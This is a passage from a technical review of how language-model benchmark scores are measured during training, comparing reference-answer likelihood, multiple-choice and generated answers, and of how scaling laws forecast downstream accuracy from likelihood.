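Multiple choice did well on every benchmark, while reference likelihood did well on one and was misleading on another, TriviaQA. There, the models' written answers improved during training while the likelihood of the reference answers fell, so a developer who relied on that likelihood would have thought the model was getting worse. Ranking the models by it would have nearly reversed their correct order.

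The HumanEval row averages six languages with very different results. On Python, reference likelihood had a within-run correlation of 0.78. On C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust, it ranged from −0.28 to −0.43. Python also gave the only result in which likelihood clearly beat multiple choice at ranking models, with a correlation of 1.00 against 0.20. The programming problems are the same in every language, and Hangya and colleagues don't explain why the results differ.

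GSM8K is the exception in the other direction. Multiple-choice accuracy there rose quickly early in training and then more slowly, whereas generated answers improved suddenly late in training. The team suspects that the distractors were too easy. When the team scored only the final number, without the working, the within-run correlation for reference likelihood fell from 0.81 to 0.13. For multiple choice, the same change lowered the within-run correlation from 0.71 to 0.48 but raised the pooled one from 0.51 to 0.90.

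The kind and number of distractors mattered surprisingly little. Random distractors gave within-run correlations of 0.86 on TriviaQA and HumanEval and 0.71 on GSM8K, almost the same as plausible ones did. Random distractors worked slightly better for small models and slightly worse for large ones. Using an average of six distractors per SQuAD question instead of three raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.88.

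Multiple-choice accuracy could track generated answers even when the questions came from a different benchmark. Accuracy on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, had a within-run correlation of 0.85 with generated answers on TriviaQA. BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, reached 0.79 with SQuAD, although its pooled correlation was only 0.09 and its ranking correlation was −0.30. So a developer could have followed a model's progress on TriviaQA better with MMLU than with the likelihood of the correct TriviaQA answers. But the MMLU result is also a reason to be less impressed by the high correlations in the table. A shared upward trend could account for much of them, as in the parity experiment, so a within-run correlation of 0.87 doesn't show that multiple choice would detect a temporary decline.

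### Forecasting the generative score

Hangya and colleagues also tested whether a low-compute score could replace some of the generative tests. At each checkpoint, they fitted a straight line to both scores from each of the previous three checkpoints, then used it to predict the generative score from that checkpoint's low-compute score.

With multiple choice and plausible distractors (taken from the same passage for SQuAD), the average error was 2.5 percentage points on HumanEval, 3.1 on GSM8K, 4.6 on SQuAD and 5.4 on TriviaQA. With reference likelihood, it was 7.1 points on TriviaQA, 66 on SQuAD and 192 on HumanEval, more than the full 100-point scale. On GSM8K, the error was so large that the paper lists it as infinite.

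GSM8K is also the benchmark where reference likelihood had its best within-run correlation, but a score can follow the general trend of a run and still be useless for forecasting from three points. For example, if the three likelihoods are almost equal, the fitted line can be nearly vertical, and a tiny change in likelihood then produces an absurd forecast. On TriviaQA, the likelihood moved in the wrong direction, but the forecast was tolerable because a fitted line can slope downwards.

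The multiple-choice errors look small, but the paper doesn't compare them with those of the simplest forecast, which assumes the generative score hasn't changed since the last test. The missing comparison matters a good deal on GSM8K, because the models wrote very few correct answers for most of training (under 0.2%, according to the paper), so a forecast of zero would often have been close.

### What dropping the distractors saves

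The team timed all three formats on one graphics card, using the three Pythia models. The table gives the average minutes per checkpoint. The last two columns are calculated from these averages.

| Benchmark | Generation | Multiple choice | Reference likelihood | Likelihood against generation | Likelihood against multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.80 | 7.08 | 2.36 | 6.3 times faster | 3.0 times faster |
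| TriviaQA | 30.51 | 2.27 | 1.49 | 20 times | 1.5 times |
| SQuAD | 71.68 | 12.92 | 4.11 | 17 times | 3.1 times |
| HumanEval | 114.92 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 176 times | 1.4 times |
| All four | 231.91 | 23.15 | 8.61 | 27 times | 2.7 times |

Most of the saving comes from giving up generation. A developer who switches from generation to reference likelihood saves about 223 minutes per checkpoint on the four benchmarks, but switching to multiple choice would also have saved 209 of those. Dropping the distractors accounts for the remaining 15.

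The paper reports that multiple choice was on average more than 35 times faster than generation. This average depends heavily on code, where the programs are long. Multiple choice was 131 times faster on HumanEval but only 2.1 times faster on GSM8K. Over all four benchmarks, it took a tenth of the time in total.

Dropping distractors speeds up scoring more for larger models, because fixed overhead, such as starting the test, takes up a smaller share of the total time. For the 1-billion-parameter model, scoring TriviaQA took slightly longer with reference likelihood (1.22 minutes) than with multiple choice (1.13). For the largest Pythia model, reference likelihood was twice as fast on TriviaQA and 3.3 times as fast on SQuAD and GSM8K, close to the maximum of four for questions with four options. However, SQuAD prompts contain a whole passage and GSM8K prompts contain five worked examples,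 so reusing the stored prompt would probably narrow the gap, especially on SQuAD, where the answers are short.

*Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training*, a blog post from the team's institute, Fraunhofer IIS, recommends multiple choice for frequent checks and generated answers for occasional spot checks. This seems like the right reading of the results, since multiple choice takes only fifteen minutes per checkpoint on one card and its score moves in the right direction. The team has also published its multiple-choice versions of the benchmarks, so other developers don't have to create distractors for them.

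### Were the ignored wrong answers to blame?

Hangya and colleagues take their results as evidence that monitoring has to account for wrong answers, in line with what Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found in 2024 about predicting the abilities of larger models. But the experiment shows only that one version of the score failed, and several things besides the omission of wrong answers could have made it fail.

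The TriviaQA result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The correlation was negative because the log-likelihoods of the reference answers fell during training, which the team says needs further investigation. The share and mass identity offers a partial explanation. Multiple-choice accuracy on the same questions rose, so the reference answers were probably gaining on their distractors. If their share of the answer mass rose while their likelihood fell, the total answer mass must have fallen, and the wrong answers must have lost probability too. The usual worry is nearly the opposite, that a wrong answer overtakes the right one unnoticed.

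It is unclear why the mass would fall. Better models may put more probability on other ways of answering, such as a full sentence. The prompts for TriviaQA contained no worked examples, so nothing showed the model that it should give only a name. TriviaQA also lists several names for many answers (for Norway they include "Norvège" and "Norwegian state"), and some probability may have moved to those. Someone could test these ideas without training anything, since the multiple-choice runs had to compute the likelihood of every option at every checkpoint. Plotting the likelihoods of right and wrong answers separately would show whether they fell together.

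The team's explanation for GSM8K is that long answers with reasoning steps make the likelihood more reliable. Removing the steps ruined the correlation, but it also changed the task, because a model that has to give the number immediately can't work it out first. Length may help, but it can't be enough, because HumanEval's reference answers are whole programs and the likelihood still had a negative correlation in five of six languages.

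The two low-compute formats also treated answer length differently. For multiple choice, the team divided each log-likelihood by the answer's length. For reference likelihood, it added up the raw log-likelihoods over the whole benchmark, so long answers had more influence on the score. A fair test of the effect of distractors would have normalised both scores or neither. The difference probably matters more for programs than for trivia, where nearly all the answers are short.

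Prompt format differed between benchmarks too. Only GSM8K had worked examples in the prompt, and it was the only benchmark on which likelihood did well overall. The GSM8K version with only the final number had the same number of examples and did badly, so examples alone don't explain the success, but their absence could explain some of the failures on other benchmarks. For instance, some SQuAD questions have no answer in the passage, and the reference answer to one such question is the phrase "no answer in this context". Without examples of that wording, a model might detect that the answer is missing and still give the exact phrase a tiny probability.

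The samples are also small, with only five to nine checkpoints per model, so a single odd checkpoint can change a correlation considerably. Neither the within-run correlation of −0.58 on TriviaQA (p = 0.19) nor that of 0.81 on GSM8K (p = 0.12) is statistically significant by the usual standard. The apparent advantage of likelihood over multiple choice on GSM8K could easily be due to chance.

At least the pooled and ranking figures probably cover only five models, fewer than the paper suggests. When there are no ties, a ranking correlation over five models is always a multiple of 0.1, and so is every ranking correlation the paper reports for a single benchmark or language. Some of these values, such as 0.80, are impossible with eight models. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.04 for a correlation of 0.90, which is correct for five models, but with eight it would be about 0.002. The p-values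 for the pooled correlations fit about 40 checkpoints, and 40 is the number left without the three Pythia models.

Finally, the models were small, and most were weak at mathematics and programming. The team notes that likelihood might do better on larger models. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) offers some indirect support. It tests whether answers to which models assign higher probability are more often correct. The strength and even the direction of the relationship depended on the dataset, and the relationship became stronger as accuracy increased. This evidence is only suggestive because the study used answers the models had written, not reference answers.

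The study is good evidence that reference likelihood, computed in a fairly ordinary way, can track progress poorly. It is much weaker evidence about why. Studies that record the probabilities of both right and wrong strings provide better evidence about the cause.

### Preferences that stay wrong

Linguists often test language models with pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not. The grammatical sentence is the reference answer and the other is the distractor. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used BLiMP, a benchmark of such pairs with 67 classes of 1,000 each. They trained a model with Meta's OPT design and about 125 million parameters on the 100 million words of BabyLM, a corpus meant to be closer to a child's experience of language than ordinary training data. They compared the perplexities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences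 at checkpoints up to step 30,800.

In 34 classes, the grammatical sentences had the lower average perplexity both early and late in training. In nine, the ungrammatical sentences had the lower average early but the grammatical ones did later, and no class changed in the opposite direction. In the other 24, the ungrammatical sentences had the lower average both early and late, although in one of these classes the order had reversed by the last five checkpoints. Most of the sorting into these groups seems to have happened by about step 7,000.

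Manna and colleagues suggest that an early model behaves roughly like a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, and that misleading bigram statistics can push its learning in the wrong direction. One of their pairs contrasts the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. A bigram model therefore gives the ungrammatical sentence an average perplexity of 96 and the grammatical one 1,351. To get the pair right, the language model has to connect "irritating" with the missing object at the end of the sentence, a longer connection that it learns later and more weakly.

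This account of how a wrong answer can stay ahead during training is plausible, but the evidence is preliminary. The researchers set aside ten of the 24 wrong classes, five because the difference in perplexity was small and five because the sentences were badly matched. One badly matched pair is "Robert has saluted" and "Robert has gone to", where the ungrammatical sentence benefits from very common words. After inspecting the sentences in the remaining 14, they judged that 12 fit the bigram explanation, but they had not yet built a bigram model from the training data to check this.

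"Stuck" may also be too strong a word for a model this undertrained. On average, it was less accurate than every earlier system used for comparison, including one that predicts each word from only the previous four. According to the listed settings, the learning rate was supposed to increase for the first 32,000 steps, so it was still increasing at the final checkpoint. Longer training might have corrected more of the errors.

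A wrong preference can also appear and then go away. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows Pythia-160M on a task that requires choosing between two names. After a text like "Anna and Tom arrived, and Tom handed the keys to", the right choice is Anna. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, accuracy fell below chance and then recovered. Over the same steps, the model's average loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80. A model can therefore get better at predicting text while getting worse at choosing between two answers. The loss wasn't measured on the right names, however, so it doesn't prove that the reference likelihood rose.

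*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests whether models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones, using 20 checkpoints from each of ten Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. In the hardest comparison, the possible event is unusual and the impossible one fits the topic. For example, a cure for a disease might be discovered by "the guest" (possible) or "the medication" (impossible). On the other comparisons, performance generally improved with training, but on this one it never rose above chance, whatever the model's size. A wrong answer that fits the topic can apparently stay about as likely as the right one throughout training, and the right answer's probability alone would not reveal this.

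### When training on good answers raises bad ones

Fine-tuning shows the mechanism more clearly, because researchers know exactly which strings the model is learning. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of OPT on conversations for which people had chosen the better of two responses, using only the chosen responses. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

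Hong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty for bad responses in the standard training loss. That can be only part of the explanation, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of the right token at a given position must lower the total for the others. Something else must be making the bad responses more likely.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identify that force as similarity. They approximate the effect of one training step on the log-probability of some other response as a product:

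change in log P ≈ −η × A × K × G

Here η is the learning rate, A depends on the model's current predictions, K measures how strongly learning one text affects the model's predictions for the other, and G is the difference between the model's prediction and the training target. Learning a good response pushes up the probability of similar text, including a bad response to the same question, since both are fluent English on the same subject. Because probabilities add up to one, it also pushes down the probability of every response except the good one. As the model learns the training responses, G shrinks, the upward push weakens, and the downward push starts to outweigh it.

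Their experiments match this account. They fine-tuned six models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 chosen responses, and checked the probabilities of other responses every 25 updates. The chosen responses became more probable throughout. The probabilities of rejected responses and of paraphrases of the chosen ones rose slightly at first and then fell. Scrambled versions of the chosen responses, which don't resemble normal English, became less probable from the start. So the joint rise that Hong and colleagues observed may occur only early in fine-tuning.

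The early phase is probably more relevant to a developer monitoring pretraining. If a benchmark's answers aren't in the training data, the model never trains directly on them. The likelihoods of right and wrong answers then change only because the answers resemble other text, and a plausible wrong answer may resemble that text as much as the right one does.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, observed something similar on a standard benchmark. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on up to 6,615 science questions from ARC, each paired only with its correct answer. On test questions, the correct answers became more likely and accuracy rose from 60% to 66%, so the score moved in the right direction. But the most probable wrong answers hardly lost any likelihood and remained nearly as likely as the correct ones.

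On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, two of the three models tested became slightly less accurate after the same fine-tuning on correct answers. One fell from 84.6% to 83.6% and the other from 73.1% to 72.5%. The drops are small, but they are a fairly clear example of likelihood training failing to improve choices, because the fine-tuning directly maximised the likelihood of correct answers to the training questions.

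The opposite pattern occurs when developers train on good and bad responses together. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, rewards a model for widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the two. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports what happened to 100 training pairs when the model was GPT-2 Medium:

| Passes through the data | Log-probability of good responses | Log-probability of bad responses | Gap |
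|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Judged by reference likelihood alone, the model got steadily worse, even as it separated good responses from bad ones more clearly. A thousand passes through 100 examples is an extreme case, but Ren and Sutherland saw both kinds of response lose probability within eight passes. They found that pushing down an already improbable response tends to move probability to whatever output was already most likely, which may be neither of the two responses. In their experiment, the log-probability of the model's top choices rose from −113 to −63. The falling score therefore reflected a real change in the model, but not a change in which of the two responses it preferred.

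The newest results are more mixed. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about fictional events, mixed with ordinary text, and compared several training methods. They then asked questions about fictional events that the training documents had not covered. The table gives the average loss on the reference answers (lower is better) and the accuracy on four-option questions.

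| Model | Loss on reference answers | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.82 | 35.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 8.48 | 32.7% |
| Standard, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 8.15 | 33.1% |
| ASFT, which adds the same penalty but gives less weight to improbable tokens | 8.48 | 31.1% |

Reference likelihood correctly shows here that fine-tuning did harm, and it ranks the same method best as accuracy does. But it can't distinguish standard fine-tuning from ASFT. Their losses are almost identical, and which one had the lower loss changed across the three repetitions of the experiment, while standard fine-tuning was more accurate in all three. The differences in accuracy are only a point or two, on a test where guessing gives 25%.

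Ng and Dodgson also measured the likelihood of 200 TriviaQA answers before and after training. The loss rose from 3.04 to 4.10 with standard fine-tuning, and to 3.41 with ASFT. They treat this as a measure of how much the model retained. It may well be, but they didn't test whether the model still chose or wrote the right answers. In Hangya and colleagues' study, the likelihood of TriviaQA answers also fell, even though the models were getting better at trivia.

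## Predicting accuracy from likelihood as models grow

Developers want to know how accurate a large model will be before they pay to train it. They usually train small models, fit a curve that relates results to compute, and extend the curve. This curve, called a scaling law, predicts training loss well but benchmark accuracy much less well. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difference to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Their evidence for the cause is better than Hangya and colleagues', because they calculated scores with and without the wrong answers from the same probabilities on the same questions. Prompt format and length normalisation therefore can't explain the difference.

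### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The models ranged from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, and several families included checkpoints from the middle of training. They estimated each model's training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), as six times its parameters times its training tokens. For each question and each family, they calculated the correlation between compute and the score on that question. The figures below use rank correlation, which is 1 if every model with more compute has a higher score.

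Accuracy is calculated in several steps, starting from the log-likelihood of the reference answer. The table shows each step for ARC Challenge.

| Score on one question | How the tester gets it | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Add the log-probabilities of the reference answer's tokens | about 90% |
| Probability | Undo the logarithm | about 90% |
| Answer share | Divide by the total answer mass | about 40% |
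| Brier score | Add up the squared errors in the shares of all listed answers | little or no change |
| Accuracy | Mark the question right if the reference answer has the largest share | lower still |

Undoing the logarithm leaves the models in the same order, so it can't affect a rank correlation. The large drop in correlation comes at the next step, when the calculation includes the wrong answers. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. The scores came out in the same order, from most to least correlated with compute, in at least 82% to 90% of the comparisons across benchmarks and model families, depending on the type of correlation.

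The negative result for the Brier score is useful. Earlier work had shown that some sudden jumps in ability disappear when researchers replace accuracy with a continuous score. The Brier score is continuous, but it has the same problem as the answer shares because it uses them.

The final drop, from the Brier score to accuracy, happens partly because accuracy on a single question is either zero or one, which limits how closely it can correlate with compute. Suppose every model below some level of compute gets a question wrong and every model above it gets the question right. Accuracy can't be more predictable than this, yet its correlation with compute is at most about 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the change happens somewhere in the middle half of the models. This limit doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, since the answer share can take any value between zero and one.

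### Why the changes do not cancel

Changes in the probabilities of wrong answers don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because accuracy depends on which answer is most probable. Suppose that on each of two questions, a model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.20 and each of the three wrong answers 0.15, so it gets both questions right. If one wrong answer on the first question rises to 0.25 and one on the second falls to 0.05, the average probability of a wrong answer stays the same. But the model now gets the first question wrong, and the change on the second can't make up for this because the model already had that question right.

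Probability can also move between two wrong answers to the same question. If the three wrong answers go from 0.15 each to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the model's choice changes even though the reference likelihood and the answer share stay the same. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that forecasting accuracy requires predicting the probability of each wrong answer to each question. The average probability of wrong answers over a benchmark is little help in predicting whether any one of them will become more probable than the right answer.

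Such predictions might be possible. Right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute increases, probably because larger models know better what kind of answer to expect. However, among questions where the reference answer has the same probability, the probability on wrong answers can differ by several orders of magnitude. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.01, for example, it holds 99% of the combined probability of right and wrong answers when the wrong ones total 0.0001, but only 2% when they total 0.50. Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone could fit a separate trend to each wrong answer and extend it accurately.

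### Easier to predict, but not more accurate

These results show that reference likelihood is easier to predict than accuracy, but not that it is a better measure of accuracy. Correlation with compute can't be the only criterion for choosing a score, because compute correlates perfectly with itself but contains no information about any answer.

The drop from 90% to 40% may have a cause other than noise in the answer share. On some questions, larger models may be no better at distinguishing the right answer from the wrong ones. A flat answer share would then be accurate, and a steadily rising likelihood would hide the lack of progress. Schaeffer and colleagues' correlations can't separate this from random fluctuation, and both probably contribute.

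Their plots of individual questions also show that each score is a weak predictor of the next. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, and on the conceptual physics part of MMLU, almost any probability of the reference answer could occur with almost any answer share. An answer share above one half guarantees that the model is right, but below that, the share was a weak predictor of accuracy.

### Forecasting in two steps

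Developers forecast accuracy from the likelihood of the reference answers, sometimes with good results. They first predict that likelihood from the size of the training run, then use a second fitted curve to convert it into accuracy.

Meta used this method for its 405-billion-parameter model, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. The developers trained small models with up to 10²² FLOPs each and fitted a straight-line relation between compute and the normalised log-likelihood of the correct answers on ARC Challenge. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, relating that log-likelihood to accuracy. For this second fit they also used the older Llama 2 models, which had been trained with much more compute than the small ones, so they didn't have to predict accuracy at high likelihoods from weak models alone. The final model used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest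 of the small ones, and the developers report that the forecast was only slightly too low. This is impressive, but it is a result for one model on one benchmark.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method more thoroughly. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to forecast two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. All 16 together used about 1% of the compute of the two targets. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the bits per byte of the reference answers, the first step is

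L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second step is

accuracy = a ÷ (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here a and b set the upper and lower limits of the curve, k its steepness and L₀ its midpoint. The team fitted all the constants separately for each benchmark. They could use about 1,400 checkpoints for the second step, because those from the middle of training fell on nearly the same curve as finished models. They left out the first 10% of each run, which was too noisy, and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy.

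The forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points over eight benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. All these forecasts concern answer-text scoring. The team also tried replacing L with either the loss on C4, a large collection of English web text, or a loss they call TaskCE, which takes wrong answers into account. TaskCE is essentially the negative logarithm of the answer share, calculated from length-normalised likelihoods. The table gives the errors in percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, with averages calculated from the rows.

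| Benchmark | Reference answers only | With wrong answers (TaskCE) | Ordinary web text (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 13.1 | 0.9 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

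TaskCE, which takes wrong answers into account, did poorly in the middle column because the team had to forecast the loss as well as predict accuracy from it. Given the large models' true losses, TaskCE predicted their accuracy with an average relative error of 2.75%, against 3.6% for the reference answers alone. Forecasting the loss caused trouble because TaskCE values lie in a very narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options, a TaskCE of 0.69 means guessing and 0.65 means 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in the forecast loss makes the predicted accuracy badly wrong. The range is probably so narrow because dividing by length before comparing the answers pushes their scores close together. A score that used whole-answer probabilities might do better. In this experiment, at least, including wrong answers made the score better at predicting accuracy but harder to forecast, which fits what Schaeffer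 and colleagues found.

The last column shows that loss on ordinary web text, which involves no benchmark questions, gave smaller errors on average than reference likelihood for both target models. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer the reference answers because they gave better forecasts on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because web text may be a poor guide to tasks in other subjects. This argument is reasonable, but eight benchmarks are not enough to settle it.

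The average also doesn't show how the errors in the two steps combine. On ARC Challenge, with the 7-billion-parameter model, the relative errors were 7.0% in the first step and 7.6% in the second, and the combined error was 16.9%. On BoolQ, which the team left out of the main eight because it was noisy, the errors in the two steps were 11.4% and 4.3%, but the combined error was only 1.8%. A good final forecast may therefore be partly luck. Noise between neighbouring checkpoints was a fairly good warning sign, and a developer can measure it before training the large model.

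The size of the small models also matters. When the training runs used 0.1% of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. The full set of 16 could still forecast a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy to within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, but errors on the other benchmarks were generally larger.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, also forecast in two steps, but they used the loss on C4 rather than the likelihood of reference answers. They trained 104 models on three datasets and related this loss L to the average error rate over 17 tasks:

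average error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

For 6.9-billion-parameter models, the relative error in the forecast average was 0.05% when the training dataset was RedPajama, 0.14% when it was C4 and 2.94% when it was RefinedWeb. Forecasts for single tasks were far worse. On HellaSwag, the relative errors were 26%, 80% and 82%. If the true error rate were 40%, an 80% relative error would mean a forecast of 8% or 72%.

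Errors on different tasks evidently offset one another in the average, so its accuracy is of little use to a developer who cares about one particular skill. That accuracy also depended heavily on the largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. When the team removed it from the data used to fit the curve, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Bhagia and colleagues, however, forecast HellaSwag to within about two points. They had more and better-trained small models, which probably explains much of the difference.

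### What the fitted curve absorbs

A curve can convert reference likelihood into accuracy, even though reference likelihood contains no information about wrong answers. That information comes from the measured accuracies of the models used to fit the curve, which depend on wrong answers. The curve therefore reflects how often, on average, a wrong answer was more likely than the right one at each level of reference likelihood. If this relationship holds for a new model, the curve can predict its accuracy without anyone scoring its wrong answers.

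This also explains why the forecasts are good even though changes in the likelihood of wrong answers don't cancel. The average effect of those changes on accuracy isn't zero, but it can be stable within one family of models, and the curve estimates that average.

The fitted curves of Bhagia and colleagues show how much it varies between benchmarks. For MMLU, the curve is

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74 ÷ (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

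At 0.77 bits per byte, this gives an accuracy of about 50%. The same value corresponds to about 54% on ARC Challenge, 62% on HellaSwag and 66% on ARC Easy. All four benchmarks generally offer four options, so the number of options can't explain the differences. That leaves the strength of the wrong answers and how the likelihoods vary from question to question. The two ARC sets are an especially useful comparison because both consist of school science questions, with the harder ones in the Challenge set.

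The curves also show how precise the first step has to be. At the steepest point of the MMLU curve, an error of 0.01 bits per byte becomes an error of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy. On HellaSwag, the same error becomes 2.3 points.

### One step or two

A developer who needs measured accuracies to fit the second curve might ask why the likelihood is necessary at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that it is better to predict accuracy directly from compute. Their formula has only two constants:

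−log Q = A ÷ C^α

C is the training compute, and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice benchmarks so that guessing scores zero. The formula holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and tested it on larger runs. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 1.5 percentage points. Two-step forecasts on the same models were off by 4.4 points when the second step was a straight line and 4.7 when it was a sigmoid.

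In these models, log-likelihood and several other scores all tracked accuracy closely, and a sigmoid explained more than 95% of the variation, so the second step alone doesn't explain the larger errors. Krajewski and colleagues attribute them to the second step amplifying mistakes made in the first. They also write that the two-step curves often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse. That may be true of individual benchmarks such as ARC Challenge, but in their averages the direct formula fitted the small models better too.

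Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. Their direct forecasts had an average error of more than 30 points. But they fitted a formula with seven constants to just 16 finished models, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not change with model size at all. These results are stronger evidence against that formula than against direct forecasting in general.

The Apple result has an important limit: its largest test model had only 6.7 times as much compute as the models used for fitting. The 13-billion-parameter model that Bhagia and colleagues forecast had about 200 times as much as their largest small model. A direct fit to accuracy is clearly a strong alternative over the shorter range, but nobody has shown that it would forecast better over the longer one. Measures other than compute and likelihood can also predict accuracy. A token-based score in *Forecasting Downstream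 Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicted later accuracy with about half the error of forecasts from compute or validation loss.

### When small models score near zero

Reference likelihood should be most useful when accuracy is still at the level of guessing. Krajewski and colleagues, for instance, had to exclude models that scored less than five points above chance. But a two-step forecast has the same problem at its second step, because if every small model scores near zero, there is no data for learning how likelihood translates into accuracy.

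van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, demonstrated this on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. They used Delphi, a family of open models trained with up to 10²³ FLOPs, and measured the bits per byte of the worked solutions. When they fitted both steps to the smaller models only, the forecast was practically a flat line at zero, and the error for the largest model was 16 to 24 percentage points. That model solves about a quarter of the problems, so the forecast missed nearly everything it had learned to do.

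The team then added eleven stronger models from other developers to the data for the second step. This fixed the sigmoid fit, but the forecast was still inaccurate because the largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in predicted bits per byte became large errors in accuracy. A developer training a model stronger than any available one would also have no such models to add.

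Their own solution is to make the benchmark easier. They show the small models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token, and measure how accuracy rises with the amount of help. They then fit one curve to compute and help together and use it to forecast accuracy without help. With help from a stronger model, a curve fitted to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the largest model's accuracy, 25.9%, to within 3 points. A direct forecast that used no help was 13 points too low. But measuring accuracy with help requires generating answers, so the method gives up much of the saving that makes reference likelihood attractive.

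Changing the prompt style causes a similar problem. Bhagia and colleagues tried to forecast accuracy when models answer with option letters, a format in which small models can only guess. Of the two large models, the 7-billion-parameter one went from guessing to rapid improvement after about 70,000 training steps (roughly 290 billion tokens), and the 13-billion-parameter one after about 20,000 (roughly 170 billion tokens). For each model, the change came at the same time on every benchmark, which suggests that the models were learning to use the letters rather than learning the subjects.

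No sigmoid could describe this whole process. Even after the jump, the two models needed different curves, although they came from the same family and had trained on the same data mixture. When the team fitted a separate curve to each model's checkpoints from after the jump, the forecasts of final MMLU accuracy were within 0.3 and 0.4 points. This took checkpoints from the first quarter of training for the larger model and the first half for the smaller one. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to extend a run already under way, but the method works only after the jump, which is probably what that developer would most like to predict.

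### How often the trend is regular

The studies above mostly concern benchmarks that the researchers had reason to think suitable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had results and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or had no visible trend.

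The 39% figure is probably too low as a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its results came close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, although the Llama 3 developers and Bhagia and colleagues fitted curves of that shape. Many of the models were also small, and Gadre and colleagues had set aside 29 of the tasks because no model of 154 million parameters scored at least ten points above chance. The curves also predict accuracy from loss on general text, not from reference likelihood. Still, the result is a good reason to check a new benchmark before assuming it has a usable curve.

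Their comparison of two sets of experiments is more directly relevant to wrong answers. Ten tasks appeared in both sets, and the trends looked different on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one set and improved cleanly in the other. One difference was that Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices. Removing a distractor doesn't change the likelihood of the reference answer, but it can change which answer scores highest, so any curve that predicts accuracy from likelihood has to change too. The models and prompts also differed, so the number of choices may not explain the whole effect.

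On BoolQ, one set of models appeared to show no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal the improvement visible in the other set.

### New data and later stages of training

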